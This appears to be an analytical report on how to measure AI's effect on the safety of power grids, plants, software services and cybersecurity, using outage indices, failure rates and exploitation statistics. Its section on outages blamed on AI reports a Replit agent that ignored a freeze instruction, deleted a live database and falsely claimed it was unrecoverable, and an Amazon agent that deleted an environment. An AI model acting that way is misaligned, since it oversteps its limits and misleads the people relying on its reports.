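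The same AI can therefore help a lot or do harm, depending on whether people or the AI write the first list. Siddique's alternatives are to have people and AI work separately, have people write the list and then ask the AI what is missing, or limit the AI to tasks such as formatting.

The argument is plausible but theoretical. Siddique's figure that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI's draft is an estimate rather than a measurement. An experiment could settle much of the question. Researchers would give teams the original designs of plants that later had accidents, randomly assign each team to start with or without an AI draft, and count how many of the known causes each team found. They would need to choose accidents that were not in the AI's training data.

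### What outage figures can show

Utilities summarize power cuts with three standard indices. SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of interruptions that the average customer has in a year. SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is how long the average customer goes without power in a year. CAIDI, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is the average length of an interruption:

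$$\text{SAIFI} = \frac{\text{customer interruptions}}{\text{customers served}}, \qquad \text{SAIDI} = \frac{\text{customer minutes without power}}{\text{customers served}}, \qquad \text{CAIDI} = \frac{\text{SAIDI}}{\text{SAIFI}}$$

Suppose a utility has 100,000 customers. In one year, a storm cuts off 20,000 of them for three hours, and a failed transformer cuts off 10,000 for half an hour. An AI that spots failing equipment would have prevented the second outage.

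| | Both outages happen | AI prevents the transformer failure |
|---|---|---|
| SAIFI | 0.30 interruptions | 0.20 interruptions |
| SAIDI | 39 minutes | 36 minutes |
| CAIDI | 130 minutes | 180 minutes |

Customers are better off with the AI, but the average interruption has become longer. An evaluator who looked only at CAIDI would conclude that the AI had made the utility slower to restore power.

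The indices can also make automation look better than it is. American utilities normally leave out interruptions of five minutes or less. If software reroutes power around a fault in four minutes, the outage doesn't appear in any of the three indices, even though a factory may have lost a day's production.

Weather is a bigger obstacle to measuring AI's effect on power grids. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American customer went without power for about 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and hurricanes caused most of it. Without major events, the figure is around two hours a year. If AI prevented a tenth of those ordinary outages, each customer would lose power for about 12 fewer minutes a year, which is too little to detect in a total that varies by several hours. Utilities also publish figures that exclude major storms.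 AI's effect would be easier to detect in these, but new cables and better tree trimming change them too.

National outage figures therefore can't show whether AI has made grids more reliable, and general accounts of AI in infrastructure don't show this either. Coldicutt and colleagues list fault detection and predictive maintenance among AI's uses, but their infrastructure case studies cover vehicles and finance. The guidance from CISA and its partners includes a 25% reduction in downtime, but only as a target in a fictional example about a generator.

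It is similarly hard to tell whether AI has reduced the number of wildfires started by power lines. Since 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest utility, has set equipment on many lines in high-risk areas to cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault. These settings don't need AI, so a fall in the number of fires could be due to them instead. AI cameras that recognize smoke detect fires only after they have started, so they may reduce the area burned but not the number of fires.

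A utility could measure the effect of its AI tools by randomly choosing half of its lines to get AI-guided inspections first. It would then compare outages and fires per mile between the two halves over the same seasons, so that both had similar weather.

### When data centers disconnect

AI also affects grids because the data centers that run it use a lot of electricity. That demand has nothing to do with how well a utility's own AI tools work, so the two effects should be counted separately.

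On July 10, 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches repeatedly reconnected the line, and the voltage dipped six times in less than 90 seconds. Data centers in the area switched to backup power, so the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

A January 2025 review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, found that many data centers had protective equipment that counted voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, the equipment switched the computers to backup power until staff reconnected them to the grid by hand.

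A sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous to a grid as the loss of a power station. Generators produce more than customers use, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise too far, other equipment disconnects as well. In July 2024, neither rose that far. Frequency stayed at a safe level, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. But NERC warned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of this much demand, and that the risk would increase as data centers grew.

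This was a correlated failure, like the stoppage of driverless taxis in Wuhan. The protective equipment worked as designed for each building, but many buildings had similar settings, so they disconnected together. SAIFI and SAIDI would barely change, because the data centers kept running on their own power and households did not lose theirs. Utilities would have to record how much demand disconnects after each voltage dip and test whether new data centers can stay connected through several dips in a row.

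Not all of these data centers ran AI, and nobody has published how much of the 1,500 megawatts was for AI. The event shows how large groups of data centers can affect a grid, and AI is a main reason companies are building more of them.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The voluntary December 2025 guidance comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its clearest recommendation is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants and similar systems.

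The agencies give several reasons. Language models can produce plausible falsehoods, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The models' reasoning is also hard to audit after an incident. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy would not by itself make them predictable enough for a safety certificate.

The recommendation allows a language model to serve as an extra check. For instance, a model might read the maintenance log and warn that somebody had left a safety valve closed. The check is safest if the model can request a shutdown but never cancel one, because then a wrong answer can cause an unneeded shutdown but can't disable the plant's protection.

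For other kinds of AI, the agencies want a person to approve important actions and the plant to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI performs badly. They also want staff to practice running the plant without the AI. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in, because attackers could use that connection.

The agencies also ask operators to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a plant has 2,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail next month. An AI that flags nine of the 10, and wrongly flags only 2% of the others, will produce 49 alerts, 40 of them false. A crew that finds nothing wrong four times out of five may start to ignore the alerts. The agencies also warn that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

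The advice is sensible, but it is based on engineering judgment rather than accident counts. Operators who follow it still have to find out whether AI makes their own plant safer.

### A procedure for thin records

An evaluator can start by counting events that are far more common than accidents. AIChE's 2021 conference talk *Process Safety and AI* describes dynamic risk analysis, which combines data on near-miss alarms with Bayesian statistics, a method for updating an earlier estimate as evidence comes in.

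For example, engineers might expect one disturbance in 10 to get past the operators and trigger the automatic shutdown, and give that estimate the same weight as a record of two shutdowns in 20 disturbances. After the plant installs AI, 10 of the next 40 disturbances trigger the shutdown. The updated estimate is (2 + 10) / (20 + 40), or one in five. The share appears to have doubled, which is a reason to investigate long before anyone is hurt. Estimating the chance of a disaster from this share requires further assumptions about how the remaining protections fail.

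Each of the usual measures has a weakness that the evaluator should check for:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Times that pressure, temperature or voltage passed a safe limit | New sensors find more of them |
| Unneeded shutdowns | Shutdowns after which engineers found no danger | Staff may loosen the limits to avoid them |
| Missed alarms | Faults that the AI failed to flag before somebody found them another way | Faults that nobody found don't count |
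| False alarms | Alerts that led to an inspection and no fault | A part may look sound and still be close to failing |

The evaluator should identify near misses from sensor readings rather than alarm counts. Some AI systems decide which alarms operators see, so the number of alarms can fall without the plant becoming safer. The evaluator should also look at unneeded shutdowns, because restarting a plant is itself risky.

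If a crew replaces a bearing after an alert from maintenance AI, nobody will find out whether the old one would have failed. The crew can examine the old bearing for wear and inspect a random sample of machines that the AI did not flag. Engineers can also test the AI on recordings of known faults to see how many it detects.

Selvam D and colleagues propose introducing AI in three stages, and evaluators can use each to answer a different question. In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and records what it would do, but nobody acts on its choices. The evaluator compares them with what happened. By the rule of three, if the AI makes no dangerous recommendation in 300 disturbances, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A single plant with two serious disturbances a year would need 150 years to record 300, so the evaluator has to use simulators or combine the records of many similar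 plants.

In the advisory stage, operators see the AI's recommendations but make the decisions. This stage can show how people respond to the advice, which shadow operation can't because they don't see it. The plant can turn the advice on only in randomly chosen weeks, then compare how often readings pass their safe limits with and without it. Detecting a 20% reduction takes roughly 350 such events without the advice and 280 with it, if the events are independent. The weeks without advice can also show whether operators have lost skills by relying on it.

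The AI should adjust the process only after these two stages, at first within narrow limits and with the old controls ready to take over. This third stage can cause new problems because the AI now changes the conditions it measures. It might lower the temperature, detect a drop in pressure, raise the temperature again and set off swings that keep growing. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how many extra near misses or shutdowns will send the plant back to the advisory stage.

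## Finding AI's part in software failures

A software failure counts as an accident when it stops an essential service. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted several British banks and the payment app Venmo for hours. The CrowdStrike crash similarly disrupted airlines and hospitals in 2024. Attackers can also stop services by exploiting flaws in code, but those outages are a separate problem because their frequency depends on how often attackers try.

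AI now writes a large share of new code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share at Google rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026. *AI in engineering*, a podcast from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, puts AI's share of merged code at more than half. So AI will have written some of the code behind many outages even if it makes no more mistakes than people do.

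### Failures per change and failures per month

Companies usually track the change failure rate (the share of changes to live software that degrade the service and need repair), the time it takes to recover, and the number of outages per month. Some also track the rework rate, the share of releases that were unplanned and fixed a bug users had run into. RedMonk (2025) notes that unplanned fixes are usually more common than outright failures.

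Suppose a company adopts AI coding tools, with these results:

| | Before AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Share of changes that cause a failure | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| Failures per month | 5 | 9 | 80% |

The 20% rise in failures per change is the relevant figure for an engineer deciding how carefully to check a change, but a hospital that depends on the software needs to know about the 80% rise in total failures, because every failure affects it, however many other changes went well. At the old rate of failures per change, 150 changes would have caused 7.5 failures, so the faster pace accounts for 2.5 of the four extra failures and riskier changes for the other 1.5.

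A hospital whose software failures rise from 5 to 9 a month can still lose less service if it recovers faster. If each failure used to last two hours and now lasts one, the hospital loses 9 hours of service a month instead of 10.

The company will probably notice that monthly failures have risen long before it can explain why. Detecting a rise from 5 to 9 failures a month takes about seven months of records before the rise and seven after. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of changes that fail takes about 8,000 changes of each kind, and making 8,000 changes takes more than four years even at the faster pace.

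### The DORA survey

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys software workers every year. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. The report scored each person's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, trusted its output and turned to it when they had a problem. It then compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes.

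In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% slower delivery and 7.2% more instability, meaning more failed changes and rework. In 2025, respondents who had adopted AI more reported faster delivery and better code, but still more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement" but were "decidedly an improvement".

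The survey depends on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. DORA cites a trial by the evaluation group METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, although they believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. The adoption score also includes trust in AI. Someone whose AI-written code has just caused an outage may trust AI less and get a lower score, which would make AI look safer than it is. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the instability.

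These answers also describe an earlier way of working. In 2025, 61% of respondents said they never used AI agents, which make changes with little supervision.

### Comparing AI-written and human-written changes

Company records don't rely on people's memories, which can be faulty. Tran and colleagues at Google logged which parts of the code came from AI as engineers wrote it. They followed 3.52 million changes over a year and compared outcomes for those written in C++. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched 180 million public code repositories for traces of AI agents. Both studies counted reverts, in which developers undo a change they had already accepted.

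| Changes compared | Measure | AI | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, C++ | Build failures | | | About 1.3 |
| Google, C++ | Reverts | | | About 0.9 |
| Claude Code, public code | Reverts | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 |
| Aider, public code | Reverts | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.18 |
| OpenHands, public code | Reverts | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 |

A build failure means the code did not turn into a working program. Automatic checks catch this before release, so it is at worst a near miss. A revert is closer to an accident, and Google's AI-written code was reverted slightly less often than human-written code.

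That result reflects a lot of help from human reviewers. They raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved on AI-written changes as on human-written ones, and a company that reviewed less carefully might see more reverts. The ratios also aren't adjusted for the size of the change. The median AI-written change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human-written one, and a longer change has more room for mistakes. Per line, the AI code probably did better than the table suggests.

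Reverts are an imperfect proxy for failures. If AI makes repairs quick to write, developers may fix a bad change instead of undoing it, and the revert rate will fall while the number of failures stays the same.

For each bug that a person fixed, Khosravani and Mockus also checked whether AI had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as expected from its share of all changes. The calculation covers only fixes that people made, so this result may not mean that Claude Code's code contains fewer bugs. More than half of Claude Code's own changes mention fixing a bug. If developers ask the agent to repair its own mistakes, the count leaves those mistakes out.

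Faros, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reports a much worse result. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes figures from the company's own 2026 data, not from DORA's survey. Faros attributes to AI a 16% rise in merged pull requests (proposed changes) per developer, a 54% rise in bugs per developer and a 243% rise in incidents per pull request.

These figures are hard to reconcile because they imply that bugs per pull request rose by about a third while incidents per pull request more than tripled. Either the bugs became much more harmful or something else changed, such as how companies log incidents. Faros also benefits if customers worry about quality, so the 243% figure needs independent confirmation.

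Spotify's experience suggests that the pace of change matters more than the quality of AI-written code. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged each month. The company revised its testing and its ability to undo releases. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer says that the strain on reliability came from the pace of change, not from "AI slop". This is plausible, since twice as many changes would cause twice as many failures if the same share of them failed. But Singer is Spotify's head of technology, and the company has not had outsiders check the diagnosis.

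Other studies count warnings from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checked 302,600 AI-written changes and found 484,366 issues. Of these, 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. The rest, about one for every six changes, were correctness or security issues. The study did not check human-written changes, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

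Warning counts also depend heavily on which patterns the checker flags. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found 429,247 defects in human-written Python code, more than in ChatGPT's code and fewer than in code from Qwen, a Chinese model. Without one large group of warnings about interfaces, the human total fell to about 227,000, roughly the same as ChatGPT's.

Randomized evidence is scarce. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment with 151 people, mostly professional developers. In the first stage, some participants added a feature to a small program with AI and others did so without it. In the second, new participants extended the resulting code without AI. They worked about as fast and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not AI had been used in the first stage. This is reassuring about maintenance, but the experiment could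 not measure outages because nobody depended on the program.

All this evidence is partly about older models. The quality comparisons in public code end in late 2025. Google's comparisons continue to spring 2026 but mix several generations of models, including simple autocomplete, so they do not show how often the models of late 2026 cause failures.

### Outages and deletions blamed on AI

In December 2025, AWS customers in a region of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, the tool that shows their spending, for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon has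 since required a second person to review access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without those permissions, but an engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete it. Amazon's explanation points to a good remedy, but it doesn't show whether agents make this mistake more often than people. To find out, Amazon would have to count how often agents and engineers each work with such permissions, and how often each deletes something important.

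Amazon's online store then had a series of outages, including one of about six hours on March 5, 2026. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal document.

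A count of failures in AI-written code would leave out this incident, although the AI contributed to it. But the engineer might have found the same outdated document without AI, and then the outage would have happened anyway. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use.

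The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

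Here the AI was clearly at fault, because it ignored an instruction and gave false information about the recovery. But the instruction was only text in a conversation. A database that required a person's approval for deletions would have stopped the agent even when it ignored the instruction, and would also stop a tired engineer from deleting data by mistake. The lack of review contributed too, since nobody saw the command before it ran.

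By contrast, Amazon's published analysis of the much larger AWS outage of October 2025 does not mention AI. It attributes the outage to two automatic programs that updated the same list of internet addresses with unlucky timing and left an entry empty. Complex software failed in this way long before AI wrote any of it, so an outage at a company that uses AI heavily is not by itself evidence that AI was at fault.

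### Failures that AI prevents

Timing errors like that one are hard to find by testing because they appear only when events happen in a rare order. If a bug shows up once in a million runs, 100,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Spotify's systems handle at least 11 million requests a second, so a bug that affected one request in a million would occur about 11 times a second.

Automated reasoning can find such bugs by checking every possible order of events instead of a sample. Engineers state a rule, such as "the address list is never empty", and the software either proves that the program always obeys it or finds a case where it doesn't. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026), written by an AWS vice president, describes an AWS technique that combines automated reasoning with AI to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software. The number of bugs found would not equal the number of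 outages prevented, because some bugs would never have caused one.

Few companies used these proofs because experts took so long to write them. AI is reducing that time. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs were correct. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, and 27% in Lean, a more general proof language. Developers have since released much stronger models. A computer checks each proof and rejects it if the AI has made a mistake, but the proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. If nobody required that the list not be empty, the program can still fail.

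AI can also catch its own mistakes before saving them. *Between the Commits* (2026) followed one program written entirely by AI and logged 105 occasions on which the AI wrote code and ran tests. Four revealed an error in the program, which the AI corrected before saving the change, and eight revealed an error in the tests. Most studies start from saved changes, so they miss these corrections. For the same reason, no comparable figures exist for people.

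After a failure, AI can help engineers find the cause. Meta reported in 2024 that a system based on the language model Llama 2 had narrowed thousands of recent code changes to five possible causes. The real cause was among the five in 42% of past investigations. This could shorten outages considerably, but to know by how much, an evaluator would need to compare recovery times with and without the tool, including cases in which all five suggestions were wrong and delayed the engineers.

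### How to attribute a failure

Companies should label AI's work when it happens, as Google does, because it is hard to recognize later. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 changes by Claude Code in public repositories. Searching only for the agent's account name would have found 3.3% of them.

Missing labels make the failure rates of AI and human code look closer than they are. Suppose AI writes half of 1,000 changes, and 6% of the AI changes fail, compared with 4% of the human ones. If only a fifth of the AI changes are labeled, the other 400 are counted as human and raise that group's failure rate to 4.9%. The AI changes then appear to fail 23% more often than the human ones, instead of 50% more often.

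The label should also record whether the AI wrote the faulty code, carried out a command such as a deletion, or gave advice that an engineer followed. Investigators can then ask whether each failure would have happened without the AI, and whether tighter permissions or a review would have stopped it.

An analyst comparing failure rates should match changes by size, how much of the code is new, and how critical the service is. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched likely AI-written code with human code and found that the two were similar in structure but that their security differences varied by programming language.

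Comparing AI-written changes with human-written ones can mislead even when the changes are well matched, because the same people review both. If AI-written changes take up most of the reviewers' time, more human mistakes may get through, which would make the AI look better. A company can avoid this by having randomly chosen teams adopt a new AI tool a few months before the others, then comparing all failures in the two groups.

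Measuring how many failures AI prevents requires a separate trial. A company can run an AI reviewer on every change but show engineers its warnings for only a randomly chosen half, though it should always show warnings about a danger to people. Suppose 6% of changes fail when the warnings are hidden and 4% fail when engineers see them. Detecting that difference takes about 1,900 changes in each half, or about two years for the company with 150 changes a month. Showing every warning would then cut its failures from nine a month to six, still one more than before it adopted AI.

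## Measuring security when attackers also use AI

Security flaws do harm when attackers look for them on purpose, unlike software bugs that cause outages when somebody happens to trigger them. Attackers can use the same AI as the engineers who are trying to find the flaws first, and they change their methods when a defense works.

As filters got better at blocking fraudulent email, attackers began telephoning people instead. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. In 2025, 11% of them began with voice calls and only 6% with email deception. An evaluator who counted only fraudulent emails would have overestimated how much safer the filters made companies.

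Even a randomized trial can give misleading results, because attackers can switch targets. Suppose attackers break into 20 of 100 similar companies a year. Researchers give an AI defense to 50 of them, chosen at random, and the attackers move on to easier targets, breaking into 2 of the protected companies and 18 of the others. The protected companies have 89% fewer break-ins than the others, but the total is still 20. The trial can't show how many break-ins there would be if all 100 companies installed the defense, because attackers would then have no easier targets among them.

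The success rate of attacks is also a poor measure of security, because it can fall while the number of break-ins rises. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, causing 10 break-ins. If AI makes attempts so easy that attackers make 10,000, and better defenses cut the success rate to 0.3%, there are 30 break-ins. Exposure is therefore better measured by the number of organizations and how long they are at risk than by the number of attempts.

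### From discovery to attack

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a repair, called a patch, and a public catalog lists the flaw under an identification number (a CVE). Each user then has to install the patch. A flaw that attackers find first, and can use before any patch exists, is called a zero-day.

Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as users, because the patch shows which part of the program was wrong. Attackers can use that information against computers that haven't installed it.

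AI can speed up almost every step in finding, repairing and exploiting software flaws. Google uses AI agents to find flaws and write repairs, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that after two flaws in print-management software were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working attacks within a day. An attack campaign that probably also relied on language models began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organizations.

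Installing patches is harder to speed up, because organizations have to test them and find a time to restart their systems. In a survey by IBM (2026), more than half of organizations used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage known flaws.

This gap matters even if nobody finds more flaws. Suppose a company takes 40 days to install a patch and attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from it. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 4 days, the company is exposed for 36.

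### How often attackers use the flaws that AI finds

In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted how many flaws found with AI's help attackers had used. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which keeps a list of exploited flaws. The sample combines a record of Anthropic's discoveries with a collection from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%.

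The 95% confidence interval for the exploitation rate of AI-found flaws runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. VulnCheck's rate for all flaws was 1.4%, so AI-found flaws could be from half to 1.6 times as likely to be exploited as flaws overall.

The two percentages are also not quite comparable. The 1.4% is the number of flaws of any age that attackers were first seen using in the first half of 2026, divided by the number of flaws published in those months. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the report, shows that 148 of the 495 newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. Without them, the rate for all flaws falls to about 1%. Attackers may therefore have used AI-found flaws slightly more often than other recent ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A proper comparison would match the flaws by publication date.

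Both rates are likely to rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Both also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as bait, and in those six months it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on them. The American agency CISA had only 12 of those 61 on its list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's own list is longer, but it must have gaps too.

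| | Earlier period | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws | About 450 (second half of 2025) | 495 |
| Median time from publication to first evidence of an attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Share exploited by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% |

The number of published flaws grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. This steady count is probably the best evidence in the report that AI had not yet caused a rush of attacks, because the 31-day limit gives nearly all the flaws an equal chance of being counted.

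The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days seems to suggest the opposite, but the growing number of recent flaws may explain part of it. For example, attackers might start using 10 flaws a year that are a few months old and 10 that are two years old. If makers then publish twice as many flaws and attackers use 20 of the newer ones, the median age falls to a few months, even though attackers are no quicker to use any given flaw.

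### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software through a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

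Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. Garrity counted 126 that had led to published flaws, one of which attackers had used. Anthropic's public ledger had 1,611 entries when it launched in May and had not grown since, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline. Garrity concludes that AI's ability to find flaws has been overhyped relative to the evidence.

Criticism of the slow disclosure is fair, but these counts can't measure how much good the program did. A finding without a published number may be a false alarm, a duplicate or a serious flaw still waiting for a patch. According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), companies that run online services often repair AI-found flaws without requesting a number.

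The single known attack doesn't settle the question either. One in 126 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4%, and we would expect few attacks if defenders repaired the flaws in time. Anthropic could help by publishing how many findings proved real and serious, and how many of those now have patches.

Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful. VulnCheck has a different interest. It sells information about which flaws to repair first, and that information is more useful to customers if attackers exploit only a few flaws.

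### Evidence that attacks are increasing

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers two more months than VulnCheck's report and shows a steeper rise. Markovic reports that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose about 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6. The number that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75 over the same periods. Attackers still used only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026.

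Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 3 a month to 7, slightly more than half of the total increase. Google's researchers say it is possible that attackers are using AI to study patches.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports 22 zero-days in August alone. One month is a small sample, and the flaws are not independent, because a single campaign can use several. For example, the attackers who targeted the print-management software in late August combined two.

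Google also found that the flaws AI discovers tend to be more serious. Half of them could let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws. This difference may reflect where researchers choose to use AI.

| Google's risk rating | Found by AI | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The bottom row may help explain why VulnCheck found similar exploitation rates. More than half of the flaws attackers used in 2026 were high-risk, and AI's discoveries don't seem to include a larger share of high-risk flaws.

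Individual cases show how attackers' use of AI has changed. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it widely, but their own mistakes probably hindered them, and the software's maker issued a patch, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September Google said it had not seen anyone use a fully automatic attack system against real targets. By November it had found one that studied new patches, wrote attacks and launched them without human involvement, Riley reports.

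These cases show what attackers can now do, but not how often they do it. Google also has a commercial interest in the threat, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes its AI defense product alongside the November findings. Most companies that publish figures on attacks also sell security products, since few others see enough attacks to count them.

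### Slow repairs and costly breaches

Verizon's annual report on data breaches, whose data cover November 2024 to October 2025, shows that defenders were falling behind before the latest AI models appeared. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), about 13,000 organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

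The organizations may have repaired about as many flaws as they did the year before. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that the number of listed flaws needing repair rose by nearly 50%. If there were 100 the year before, organizations repaired 38 and left 62 open. A year later, they repaired 26% of roughly 150, or about 39, and left about 111 open. If AI keeps adding flaws to the list and organizations can't repair them any faster, the backlog will keep growing.

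Tenable, which contributed data to Verizon's report and sells a product for managing the backlog, says attackers are "winning the race between disclosure and remediation".

TechTarget reports that 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data started with a flaw, up from 20% in the previous report. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean that more breaches started this way. If 20 of 100 breaches start with a flaw, and better password protection then prevents 35 of the others, the share rises to 31% although the number is still 20.

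Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is cutting the time attackers need from months to hours. It also says that the data predate the latest models, so the rise from 20% to 31% can't be evidence of what those models do.

IBM estimates that AI helped attackers in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than the year before. Those breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. IBM studied 602 organizations, all of which suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so its figures can't show whether breaches became more common.

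The extra $1 million may also have little to do with AI. Most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, particularly finance and energy, and breaches in finance cost an average of $6.3 million anyway. To isolate AI's effect, IBM would need to compare AI-enabled breaches with others in the same industry and at companies of similar size. The organizations also have to recognize that AI was used in an attack, which is easier with a faked video of an executive than with a program that AI helped to write.

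IBM, which sells security software, says that companies using AI for security cut the cost of a breach by almost $2 million. Those companies may also have had larger security teams and better backups, so the saving isn't necessarily due to AI.

### Why the timing figures disagree

VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days from publication to the first evidence of an attack, while Mandiant reports that the first attack comes an average of 7 days before a patch exists. Both figures can be right, because they count from different events and one is a median while the other is an average.

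| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, median | Publication of the flaw | First evidence of an attack | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Kutscher, mean | Release of the patch | First attack | −7 days (2025) |
| Help Net Security on Verizon, median | Detection of the flaw in an organization | Full repair there | 43 days (2024–2025) |

A few very early attacks can make the mean time from patch to first attack negative. Suppose attackers start using five flaws 90 days before the patch, 5 days before it, and 10, 20 and 30 days after it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 10 days after the patch, and installing the patches promptly would have stopped attacks on three of the five flaws. Patching can therefore still be useful when the mean is negative. Even for a zero-day, a patch prevents later attacks.

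VulnCheck's median is later partly because its list includes old flaws. For 55 of the 495 flaws, the first evidence of an attack came more than four years after publication.

Mandiant's series also began falling long before AI could write attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024. An evaluator who compared only 2018 with 2025 might blame AI for a change that mostly happened without it. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". He attributes most successful break-ins to human and systemic failures.

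### AI systems as a new way in

AI systems can themselves give attackers a way in, because companies connect them to confidential files, passwords and other programs. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of the total. Markovic reports that Google counted 2,076 published flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Risk per user is hard to infer from these counts, because companies were installing many more of these products over the same period.

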